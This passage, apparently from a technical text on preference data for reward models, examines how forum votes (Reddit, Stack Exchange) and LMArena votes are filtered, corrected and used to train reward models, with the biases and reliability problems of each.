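| Arbitrary upvote: change in average final score | +25% | No clear change | +11% |
| Arbitrary downvote: change in average final score | No clear change | −37% | −5% |

Preference pairs from forums usually compare comments, and the two experiments found opposite patterns for comments. The difference in how the sites ordered comments may explain this. The unnamed site ranked them by recency, so an extra vote changed the score people saw but not the comment's position. Reddit ranks comments by votes and at the time displayed only 200 by default, so in a busy thread a single downvote could push a new comment out of sight. Glenski and Weninger think this is probably why the downvoted comments did so badly.

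The Reddit result for comments also calls for caution. The program was supposed to choose each of the three treatments equally often, but the groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance would almost never produce differences that large in a sample this size, so either some comments were lost from the data or the assignment didn't work as described. The groups of posts were nearly equal.

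Still, in both experiments, one vote unrelated to the content could change the final score. Two equally good replies can get quite different totals, and a lead of one or two votes is very weak evidence that readers preferred the higher-scoring one.

Stack Exchange also shows voters another cue, the author's reputation, as a score and a set of badges beside each answer. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, used the sites' records to estimate the effects of reputation, earlier votes and position. They couldn't assign votes at random, so they looked for variables that would change one of these cues without otherwise affecting the final votes. By their estimates, ordinary regression exaggerates the effect of early votes by a factor of about two, partly because good answers attract votes both early and late. It also understates the effect of an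 author's gold badges by a similar factor. The data can't fully test the method's assumptions about those variables, but the results suggest that who wrote an answer affects its votes more than earlier studies had found.

### Matching replies by time

Gao and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a set of ranking models called DialogRPT, which predict how much response a reply will get on Reddit. They considered three kinds of response: the net votes, the number of direct answers and the length of the conversation that follows. Instead of predicting these numbers for single replies, they trained on pairs chosen as follows:

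1. Both replies answer the same comment or post, with the same conversation above them. This removes differences between popular and unpopular threads, since a dull reply in a busy thread can easily get more votes than a good one in a quiet thread.
2. The two replies appeared no more than an hour apart, so neither had a long head start.
3. The winner's lead exceeds a minimum, both in absolute terms and in its ranking among the replies. This removes pairs that a stray vote or two could have decided.
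4. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes can be the loser of a pair but never the winner.

The researchers applied these rules to Reddit data from 2011 and 2012. Of DialogRPT's 133 million pairs, which are often described as human feedback, only 40.7 million compare votes. About 47 million others compare the number of answers or the length of the conversation. The rest pair a real reply with one taken at random from elsewhere or written by a language model, and the real reply always counts as the better one.

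The models learn from these pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss as a reward model trained on paid comparisons. Training treats each pair as a labeller's choice, so any flaws in the pairs carry over into the models' scores.

The one-hour limit reduces the advantage of posting early but doesn't remove it. In a fast-moving thread, a reply posted 50 minutes before another may already be at the top of the page when the second appears. A shorter limit would match posting times more closely but leave fewer pairs.

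### Keeping only the later winners

For the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), researchers at Stanford kept a pair of replies only if the higher-scoring one was not posted first, instead of limiting the time between them. An earlier reply has had more time to collect votes, so if a later reply still scores higher, extra time can't be the reason.

Suppose a thread has three replies:

- Reply A, posted at 9:00, has 40 points.
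- Reply B, posted at 9:30, has 55 points.
- Reply C, posted at 12:00, has 12 points.

| Pair | Higher score | Later reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | Keep "B over A" |
| A and C | A | C | Discard |
| B and C | B | C | Discard |

B scored higher than A even though it was posted half an hour later. A and B both scored higher than C, but they had been collecting votes for hours before C was posted. C may be worse, or it may have been posted after the busiest part of the morning.

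Dividing each score by the reply's age doesn't reliably make the discarded pairs usable, because it assumes that readers arrive at a steady rate. If the scores were recorded at 13:00, A would have 10 points per hour, B about 16 and C 12, which would put C ahead of A. But C's 12 points might be very impressive if most readers came before noon, and might not be if a popular site linked to the thread at 12:15. SHP includes the time of each reply but not how many people read it, so we can't tell from the dataset how impressive C's score is.

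DialogRPT's rules would also discard both pairs with C, because C appeared more than an hour after the others. They would keep "B over A" if B's 15-point lead was large enough. If A instead had 55 points and B had 40, DialogRPT could keep "A over B", while SHP would discard it because A's lead might come from being posted half an hour earlier.

SHP applies several more conditions:

- The post must be a piece of text from before 2023 that its author never edited, with a score of at least 10.
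- Each reply must respond directly to the post and have a score of at least 2. Scores start at 1, so this means at least one more upvote than downvotes.
- Moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question can't have written either reply.

The researchers chose 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic-based communities, where people mostly ask questions and value helpful answers. Their subjects include cooking, law, physics and veterinary medicine. Just over half of the resulting 385,563 pairs come from the engineering, cooking, baking and "change my view" communities, and fewer than 1% come from the social science one.

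Each pair's score ratio is the winner's score divided by the loser's. For "B over A" it is 55/40, or about 1.4. Stanford suggests training only on pairs above some ratio, such as 2, which would remove this pair as well and leave nothing from the thread. The ratio also doesn't show how many votes were cast, since scores of 4 and 2 give the same ratio as 400 and 200. Without a minimum ratio, SHP can include a pair in which a reply with 3 points beats one with 2, a result that a single voter could have reversed.

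Fifty replies, the most that SHP collects from one post, can form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, although the time rule removes many of them. Because the same reply appears in many pairs, a reward model can memorise it, much as the InstructGPT team's model overfitted to pairs from the same ranking. Stanford therefore suggests using only a few pairs per post. A limit of five has become common, and *VPO* (2024), which introduces a training method that uses the vote totals, calls it the convention.

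Some descriptions of the time rule could mislead researchers who reuse the data. One line of Stanford's documentation reverses the rule, as though the winner had to be the earlier reply. The introduction states it correctly, and the field that records how much later the winner appeared is never negative. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which uses SHP to test an alignment method, describes the winner only as the higher-rated comment. That is true of the finished dataset, but building new pairs from this description would bring back the advantage of posting early.

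### The cost of the time rule

SHP keeps only the pairs in which the later reply has the higher score. If posting time had no effect on votes, this would discard about half of the pairs with different scores. It discards more than half because earlier replies tend to get more votes. Reddit has so many threads that enough pairs remain. A successor dataset, *SHP-2*, has 4.8 million pairs from Reddit and Stack Exchange in 129 subject areas.

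The remaining pairs are also an unusual selection. When an early reply really is the best, SHP drops every pair that would show it beating a later reply. More importantly, the winner in SHP is almost always the later reply, so anything common in late replies will tend to look like a mark of quality. For example, people can write "as others have said" only after others have replied. The phrase would appear more often in winners than in losers even if readers didn't care about it, and a reward model might learn to score it highly. DialogRPT avoids this problem because either reply can win, but the earlier reply still has a head start of up to an hour.

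The SHP rule also doesn't guarantee that the winner had fewer readers. A later reply can get two quick votes, rise above an earlier one and stay there all day. More people then see it, and they see it with a higher score. In the example, B had less time than A but may have had more readers. The rule makes it less likely that exposure explains the result, but doesn't rule it out.

Stanford warns that because voters can see scores, models trained on SHP may not predict what people would choose if they voted independently. It also says that the preferred reply isn't necessarily the more accurate one, since most replies don't cite sources. The history community is an exception, because its moderators expect citations. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, so their votes don't represent people in general.

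The time rule does not account for why people upvote a reply. The example in SHP's documentation comes from the cooking community, where someone asks for a quick way to separate raspberries into their seeds. One commenter suggests an enzyme that breaks down plant tissue. Another remarks that raspberry stains fade and hopes that somebody photographed a stained dress. Only the first reply tries to answer the question, but both had enough upvotes to enter the dataset.

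### Correcting the votes themselves

Another possibility is to estimate how much each bias contributed and subtract it. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, did this for 120 Stack Exchange communities. They modelled the chance that a vote is positive as

P(upvote) = σ(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

Here q is the quality of the answer, R is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L is its length relative to the other answers, and D is its position on the page, with 1 at the top. The fitted values of λ and β measure how strongly a community follows earlier votes and how much it favours answers near the top. After fitting the model, the researchers estimated how people would have voted if every answer had the same position and evenly split earlier votes.

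This gives more weight to votes that were harder to win. In one artificial example, two answers each received three upvotes, but one was always at the top of the page and the other was always below it. The answer below got the higher quality estimate, 0.486 against 0.466. In another example, two answers each had three upvotes and three downvotes. The one that received all its upvotes first got a lower estimate than the one whose votes alternated, because its later downvotes went against a visible majority.

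The true quality of Stack Exchange answers is unknown, so the researchers compared their corrected rankings with helpfulness ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. In 75% of the communities, the corrected ranking agreed with GPT-4o better than both net votes and an earlier correction method did. The agreement was still weak. In the politics community, for instance, the rank correlation was 0.08 for net votes and 0.26 for the corrected ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. Errors in GPT-4o's ratings may explain part of the remaining disagreement.

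The correction requires the order in which votes arrived and each answer's position when each vote was cast. SHP records only final scores and posting times, so researchers can't apply the correction to its pairs. The estimates also varied between communities. Votes followed the majority more closely in mathematical communities and depended more on an answer's position in politics and philosophy. A single correction for a whole forum would therefore be too strong for some communities and too weak for others.

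### Human replies and machine replies

Even perfectly corrected votes would compare only replies that people wrote. In RLHF, the reward model has to score the outputs of a language model. Forum replies may be rude, brief or wrong, but a language model can also repeat the same sentence several times or stop halfway through an answer, which people rarely do. If such replies never lose a comparison in the training data, the reward model gets no direct evidence that people dislike them.

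SHP is especially limited in this respect because both replies in every pair have at least one net upvote. The reward model is trained on pairs of good and better replies, but never on a reply that readers rejected. DialogRPT does include downvoted replies as the worse reply in a pair, but people wrote those replies too.

Gao and colleagues tested how much the difference between human and machine text matters. Five people judged each of 1,000 pairs of replies written by a language model, choosing the one they would rather send or receive. DialogRPT's scores, learned from votes, answers and conversation length, picked the preferred reply 62.9% of the time. Adding a model trained to tell real replies from random and machine-written ones raised this to 79.2%. DialogRPT had apparently missed much of what people disliked in the machine's replies because it learned from comparisons between human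 replies.

The language model in that test was related to GPT-2, and its replies were often unnatural. Current models write fluently, so a check for human-like text would probably help less now. But fluent models can also write convincing replies that are false. Among five possible replies to "I love NLP!", DialogRPT gave the highest vote score to one that offered a free textbook with a link. This is a sensible prediction on a forum, where people who offer a textbook usually have one. A language model can write the same reply when the textbook doesn't exist, and a reward model trained only on forum replies is unlikely to score it lower. Developers who use forum votes therefore often train on them first, then on comparisons of language models' own outputs.

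## What reward models learn from forum votes

Researchers call this two-stage approach preference-model pretraining. It saves the most labelling when comparisons are scarce and the reward model is large. It improves a reward model's ability to recognise wrong or flawed answers much more than its ability to predict which of two acceptable answers people will prefer.

### Votes first, comparisons afterwards

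Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested the method at Anthropic with pairs from three public sources:

- **Stack Exchange (5.8 million pairs).** An answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted it. Answers with negative totals scored −1. The team paired answers with different scores.
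- **Reddit (1.1 million pairs).** Two comments continued the same conversation, and the one with more upvotes won. The team used about 50 communities that they thought had good content.
- **Wikipedia (1.4 million pairs).** These pairs involve no votes. The team compared a section before and after an editor reversed suspected vandalism, and the restored version won.

The logarithm removes many small differences in upvotes between popular answers. Answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they can't form a pair unless the questioner accepted one of them. But an answer with one upvote still scores higher than an answer with none.

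The team trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on these pairs. They then trained each model on a small number of examples from seven tasks: the summary comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected, a test of common sense and five tests of ethical judgement. With 500 pairs from the new task, pretraining clearly raised the accuracy of models above about a billion parameters but didn't help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Only the summary task used people's comparisons of outputs, so only one of the seven tasks directly tests whether pretraining reduces the need for that kind of labelling.

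The method worked best when the team replaced each pair "A beats B" with two training examples. In one, answer A labeled "good" should score above A labeled "bad". In the other, answer B labeled "bad" should score above B labeled "good". The model then learns to sort answers into good and bad without having to rank them all. On average, this raised accuracy on the later task by 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and by 2 points with 5,000.

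Askell and colleagues think this works because a forum's ranking may conflict with the ranking that the later task requires, in which case the model would have to unlearn it. To test this, they put a list of symbols in an arbitrary order, pretrained models on scrambled versions of that order, and then taught them the original. The more scrambled the pretraining order was, the more slowly the models learned the original, and pretraining on a badly scrambled order was worse than no pretraining. Pretraining on a split into a good half and a bad half worked about as well as pretraining on a moderately scrambled order.

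The team also kept training the model to predict the text of the better answer. Without this, pretraining helped when there were very few later examples, but as their number grew it eventually did worse than no pretraining, perhaps because the model had learned trivial features such as length. Training only to predict the text gave no clear benefit, so the gains didn't come just from training on more forum text.

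In another experiment, the team replaced the losing Reddit comments with text from a language model. This worked much better on the common-sense test and somewhat better on summaries, both of which contain machine-written text, but results on ethics were mixed. *LLUMI* (2026) uses a similar idea to train a language model to write supportive replies in mental-health communities. Some of its 4,390 pairs come from Reddit votes, and others match highly voted human comments against the model's own replies. Another round of preference training follows. The pairs that include the model's replies supply the machine-written losers that forum data lacks. But if machine text always loses, a model may learn to recognise human writing instead of helpful writing.

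### Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora

Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University scaled up preference-model pretraining in *WorldPM* (2025). They first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs of replies from each. For each question, they randomly drew two replies with different net votes, counting the questioner's acceptance on Stack Exchange as one extra upvote. They describe no rule about posting times, so early replies presumably kept their advantage in votes.

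The table shows how often each model picked the better of two answers on two standard tests and how often it matched the choices of people using LMArena.

| Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | LMArena users' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4% | 72.5% | 62.8% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.9% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 60.7% | 55.1% |
| Quora | 69.0% | 60.9% | 60.2% |

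ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, scored 89.8%, 75.4% and 60.2% on the same tests. The Stack Exchange model came close to these scores or beat them without training on any chatbot answers.

It is surprising that votes on mathematics answers could teach a model to judge ordinary chatbot conversations. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied what predicts people's choices in seven fields, offers one possible reason. On the mathematics site, programs that checked formulas and proofs ranked an answer the questioner had accepted above an unaccepted one at most 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A language model applying written criteria about clear, brief and complete arguments did so about 65% of the time. Accepted answers may therefore stand out mostly for how well they explain things, which matters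 in any subject. However, simple programs can miss many errors in a proof.

Wang and colleagues chose Stack Exchange for their main experiment because they considered its votes more reliable. When they had tried removing pairs where an existing reward model disagreed with the votes, the Quora model's RewardBench score rose from 69.0% to 85.4%, but the Stack Exchange model's rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%.

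The improvement for Quora is hard to interpret because this kind of filtering also passes on the old reward model's preferences. Even if Quora's votes were random, every remaining pair would agree with the old model. A new model trained only on the discarded pairs picked the wrong answer on RewardBench at least 80% of the time. This doesn't show that the discarded votes were mistakes, since those pairs were selected because their labels contradicted the old model. The team kept all the votes, arguing that apparent contradictions may reflect real preferences.

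### Narrow and wide leads

Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with different vote leads to test whether pairs decided by a vote or two make poor training data.

| Winner's lead in votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench | LMArena users' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 79.9% | 75.2% | 63.1% |
| 3–5 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 62.6% |
| 6–10 | 85.5% | 73.2% | 62.3% |
| 11 or more | 85.2% | 71.1% | 62.5% |

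The team concluded that the size of the vote lead doesn't matter. Reward models trained on the narrowest leads scored worst on RewardBench, by about four points, but best on RM-Bench. The average across the team's five tests varied by only about one point.

These tests count only which answer gets the higher score, so they can miss large differences in how reliable the labels are. Suppose clear explanations beat unclear ones in 90% of pairs with wide leads but only 65% of pairs with narrow leads, because stray votes reverse more of the narrow ones. The best-fitting reward gap is log(0.90/0.10), or 2.2, for a model trained on the wide leads and log(0.65/0.35), or 0.6, for one trained on the narrow leads. Both models score clear explanations higher, so they pick the same winners. A large number of narrow leads can therefore be useful even though any one of them may easily be wrong.

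The lead could still matter when there are few pairs, or when developers need the size of the reward gap to be right. It affects reinforcement learning, for example, where developers subtract a penalty from the reward. *VPO* uses vote totals to set this size. If two replies have v₁ and v₂ votes, it trains towards the probability

P(first reply preferred) = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

where c is a constant that pulls the estimate towards 50%, and the experiments set it to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the corresponding reward gap is log[(v₁ + c)/(v₂ + c)]. In one cooking thread about reducing the sugar in recipes, the top comment had 101 points and another had 9. The formula gives a probability of 0.91 and a gap of 2.3. Two comments with 15 and 14 points get a probability of 0.52 and a gap of only 0.06. Ordinary training treats both pairs as equally certain wins.

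The formula treats each vote as a choice between the two replies, but forum users can upvote both or see only one. If one reply has 400 votes and another has 200, the formula estimates that about a third of people prefer the second, though many of those 200 voters may have liked the first even more.

The experiments give modest support for using the vote totals. The researchers trained language models on Reddit pairs and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their answers with those of the starting model. On general requests, a 7-billion-parameter model won 33% of the time after ordinary direct preference optimisation and 55% after the vote-based version. But a method that ignored the totals and assumed every label had a 30% chance of being reversed reached 52%. Most of the improvement may therefore come from limiting the reward gap, whether or not the limit depends on the votes. With a smaller model,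 the vote-based version won 57% of the time against 56% for ordinary training, a difference within the margin of error, while the fixed version won 50%. Shuffling the vote-based probabilities among the pairs would be a better test, because it would keep the same set of probabilities but remove their connection to the votes.

Weighting by votes can also strengthen unwanted preferences. In the Reddit data, answers that won by wide margins were longer on average than those that won narrowly, and models trained with the vote-based method wrote longer answers.

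### Fifteen million pairs

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. They used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, without the text-prediction loss that Anthropic's team had found necessary. Better starting models or the larger number of pairs may explain why their pretraining worked without it.

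The researchers tracked the loss on 12 tests during training. Three of the tests used deliberately flawed answers, such as answers containing a false fact or well-written answers to the wrong question. The loss fell steadily on all three for models of every size.

Model size mattered much more on the six tests with checkable answers, which covered mathematics, programming, scientific knowledge and following instructions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six, while the smallest improved on none. The middle model improved slightly on an easier programming test and on following instructions, but got worse on harder programming and science questions.

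The other three tests measured agreement with the subjective preferences of LMArena users, trained labellers working on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4. The loss on these tests soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

The loss can rise even if a model makes no more wrong choices, because it also rises when the model becomes more confident in the same wrong choices. If a model's reward gap on a misjudged pair grows from 1 to 3, the loss on that pair rises from 1.31 to 3.05. But more training pairs still didn't help when the team repeated the analysis with the gaps rescaled to fit each test.

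### From length to content

The team also used held-out Stack Exchange pairs to check how much the models relied on length. Early on, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer reply had won but only 57% of pairs in which the shorter one had. Longer replies tend to get more votes, perhaps because their writers put in more effort, but the model's choices followed length more closely than the votes did.

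As training continued, accuracy stayed about the same on pairs where the longer reply had won and slowly rose on pairs where the shorter one had. The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain this, because the pairs whose outcomes the model predicts worst change it most. Once the model has learned to favour longer replies, most pairs with longer winners change it little, while the pairs with shorter winners, which it keeps getting wrong, still change it a lot.

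The model could reduce its loss on those pairs by ignoring length, but it would do worse on the larger group. To improve on one group without losing accuracy on the other, it has to learn features of the content that distinguish a good short reply from a padded long one. Such features are harder to learn, which would explain why the improvement took millions of pairs. Larger models also relied less on length. The correction depended on enough examples of short replies winning, so it wouldn't work if voters always preferred the longer reply.

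### Why predictions of taste did not improve

Wang and colleagues think the tests of taste partly reward style. As the model relied less on length and formatting, it would lose accuracy on any test whose judges liked long, heavily formatted answers. When the team statistically removed the effects of length and formatting, the largest model predicted LMArena users' choices more accurately than the 7-billion-parameter model did.

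They found more support by using the reward models to pick the best of 256 answers from another language model. The chosen answers became shorter as training continued. On Arena-Hard, a test that instructs its AI judge to value concise answers, results improved until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, which gives its judge no such instruction, the largest model did best after only 0.6 million.

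But style doesn't explain everything. More training pairs didn't help on HelpSteer2 either, and removing the effects of style hardly changed the results there. The team controlled only for length and formatting, and acknowledges that the lack of improvement remains an open question. Some test labels are also wrong. In one comparison, an LMArena user preferred a proof of a false statement about divisibility, while the reward model scored the correct answer higher.

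Another explanation is that forum voters and chatbot users want different things. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared the preferences in seven datasets. They trained a network to find recurring differences between the two replies in each pair, had a language model describe them, and measured how each was related to which reply was preferred, after accounting for length.

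On Reddit, replies that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance won 10 percentage points more often, and replies with slang won 7 points more often. On LMArena, responses with headings, lists and bold text won 19 points more often, while those that refused a request won 31 points less often. These are correlations, and the Reddit results may not apply to Stack Exchange, which has a more formal culture. But they show that different groups of people can reward quite different answers.

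Movva and colleagues also point out that a dataset can only measure preferences about features that differ between its replies. People who don't want to answer a question on Stack Exchange usually don't post, so even 15 million pairs may teach a reward model very little about refusals.

Reward models can learn taste from votes when they are tested on votes from the same kind of voters. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with both stories in a pair written for the same prompt. The dataset's creators had filtered the pairs by vote lead, posting time, length and reader activity. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 new pairs. This suggests that the difficulty lies in applying one group's taste to another. However, people wrote these stories, so the result doesn't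 show that the judge would assess machine-written ones well.

Some of what a model learns from story votes is unrelated to taste. Spangher and colleagues trained a model to predict upvotes in Reddit's WritingPrompts community. It initially picked the more popular of two stories about 79% of the time, but this fell towards 73% when they removed the influence of features that seemed unrelated to quality. Written criteria reached only about 67%, so the votes also seem to reflect a shared taste that is hard to put into words. Across the seven fields, such criteria predicted community votes less well than they predicted the choices of editors and prize juries.

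Style and differences between groups could both contribute to the flat results, but the HelpSteer2 result suggests that length and formatting alone aren't enough to explain them. Having Stack Exchange users and chatbot users judge the same chatbot answers would show how much their tastes differ.

### Adding comparisons

The vote-trained models were still useful as starting points. Wang and colleagues trained them further on three preference datasets and compared the results with the same language models trained only on those datasets. They describe all three datasets as human preferences, but the scores in one of them, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy without and with training on forum votes, after removing the effects of style.

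| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs (MBPP-Plus) | 70.5 → 78.8% | 75.0 → 79.5% | 82.3 → 82.4% |
| Correct mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2% | 72.8 → 78.2% | 79.4 → 83.0% |
| Correct mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7% | 73.7 → 77.8% | 87.8 → 86.2% |
| Planted flaws (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8% | 87.3 → 88.1% | 87.9 → 87.5% |
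| LMArena users' choices | 64.8 → 66.7% | 65.1 → 66.9% | 68.1 → 68.9% |
| Harmless answers (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3% | 69.6 → 68.4% | 60.5 → 60.0% |

The largest gains came with the smallest dataset, as in Anthropic's earlier experiments. With 800,000 pairs, most gains were small and several scores fell, although one mathematics test still improved by almost four points. The forum stage also slightly raised agreement with LMArena users in all three cases, even though training on more forum pairs had not improved that agreement directly. The votes may have taught the model general features of good answers, and the later comparisons may have taught it to weigh those features differently.

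During the forum stage, the larger models became good at spotting harmful answers but also became more likely to mistake harmless requests that sounded dangerous for harmful ones. Forum votes are therefore a poor substitute for comparisons specifically about safety.

The team also tested the forum stage in Alibaba's own training process. They trained two reward models on the same in-house comparisons, but trained one of them on forum votes first. They then used each reward model to train a 32-billion-parameter language model. The forum stage raised the language model's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on programming and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. On AlpacaEval, both language models scored about 91. These tests used AI judges, so the writing result doesn't show how much human readers would notice.

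Most of the benefit came from the first 5 million forum pairs, and after that only scores on tests with checkable answers kept improving consistently. A better reward model is less useful for those questions because programs can often check the answers. For matters of taste, Wang and colleagues expect better ways of collecting and modelling preferences to help more than additional forum votes.

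## Using votes and ratings from chatbot users

Chatbot users can judge text written by language models, which forum votes don't cover. On comparison sites, they vote between two anonymous answers. In ordinary chats, they press a thumbs-up or heart button, or complain about an answer and ask again. Comparison votes work well enough for ranking models that clearly differ, although single votes are often unreliable. Button presses are riskier to train on, because people can reward an answer for being pleasant when it isn't very useful.

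### Votes between anonymous answers

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a free website that opened in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and two language models answer it side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and its organisers filter out conversations that mention those names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024.

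This design avoids several problems with forum votes, because every voter sees both answers together and nobody sees how other people voted. Unlike paid labellers, voters get no list of qualities to look for, because the organisers thought so many people would never apply one consistently. Voters choose their own prompts, so they know better than a labeller what they wanted. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and nobody checks whether they read both replies to the end. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts may differ from what people ask at work.

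The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, but it gives one score to each language model instead of one to each output. The published scores follow the Elo scale, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. Developers who train reward models use the same votes one at a time, as preference pairs. With enough votes, two models can be ranked correctly even if many individual votes are wrong, so a good ranking doesn't guarantee good training data.

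### Checking the votes

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students relabel 160 randomly chosen comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models. These experts didn't know which model wrote which answer. They looked up factual claims and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

The table shows how often people agreed, but two people could agree often without noticing the same things, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the comparisons. For example, users picked it over Llama 2 81.2% of the time, and the first expert picked it 89.4% of the time. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%, of comparisons. The chance figures are rough because they treat every vote as a choice of one answer, ignoring ties.

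| Who agreed with whom | Against Llama 2: agreement | Chance | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo: agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and first expert | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| User and second expert | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Two experts | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality, and attributed most of the disagreement between users and experts to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The chance figures suggest a more cautious reading. Users and experts agreed that GPT-4 Turbo was the better model, but agreed much less about which of its answers were bad. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of labellers, similarly warns against treating a stable leaderboard as evidence that individual labels are reliable.

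Some voters don't try very hard. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) simulated this with about 55,000 Arena votes. When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models under study moved five places in the ranking. Careless votes are hard to detect because they look like honest votes between two equally good answers. It may be easier to detect careless voters, by checking whether someone's votes as a whole rank the models very differently from everyone else's.

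Chiang and colleagues tried a statistical test of this kind on 25 normal users and 25 unusual ones, who had typed things like "hi" a hundred times. At its stricter setting, the test flagged 14 people, 13 of them unusual users. It missed the other 12 unusual users, often because they behaved normally some of the time.

### How few votes can change a ranking

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing as few as two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes would change which model ranked first.

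This is possible because the least expected results move the scores most, as in reward model training. If a model is expected to beat a weak opponent 90% of the time, a loss pulls its score down with a strength of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. Both votes that Huang and colleagues removed were losses by the second-placed model, to opponents ranked 43rd and 45th.

The result is a worst case, since the researchers searched for the most influential votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the top model. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. Similarly, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changes the top NBA team. MT-bench, a test with 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much less sensitive. Changing its winner required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the expert judges and the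 prepared questions. But MT-bench compared only six models, so a wider gap between its top two may explain some of the difference.

Dishonest votes can also change the rankings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested this on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes, to avoid contaminating the real site. A few hundred new votes were enough to improve a chosen model's rank. The researchers tried several defences and found that the site needed stronger ones. Huang and colleagues summarise other proposals, including making users log in, limiting how often they can vote and screening for malicious votes.

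These experiments measured rankings. A reward model trained on the same votes would also learn from the false ones, but a few hundred bad labels among a million would probably have little effect unless they all favored the same unusual feature.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Companies can also improve their ranking without false votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

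Picking the highest score among several versions of a model inflates the result even when the versions are equally good, because the winner was probably lucky. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With errors that large, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

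LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gap between the two copies was within the margin of error. This is true, but picking the best score gives an advantage because the scores contain error. LMArena's better argument is that the advantage shrinks as the released model collects new votes. It estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

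The critics' simulation gave a much larger boost, about 50 points for 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for 10. LMArena replied that the boost depends on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. When versions really differ, the best one may deserve part of its lead. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. But a company that selects versions this way is selecting for what Arena's voters like, which may not suit other users.

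The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a benchmark made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that an AI model judges that benchmark, so the result doesn't show a gain with human voters. The result does suggest that a company with more Arena data can tune its models to the kind of prompt people type there.

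The critics wanted LMArena to publish every private score and to cap private tests, for example at three versions at a time. LMArena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit several versions. It planned to mark retired models and, if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

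### Rising standards

Voters' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

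The same voters became harsher over time, so new arrivals can't explain the whole rise. The researchers also adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. Their data didn't include the prompts themselves, so people may have asked harder questions in ways the difficulty labels missed.

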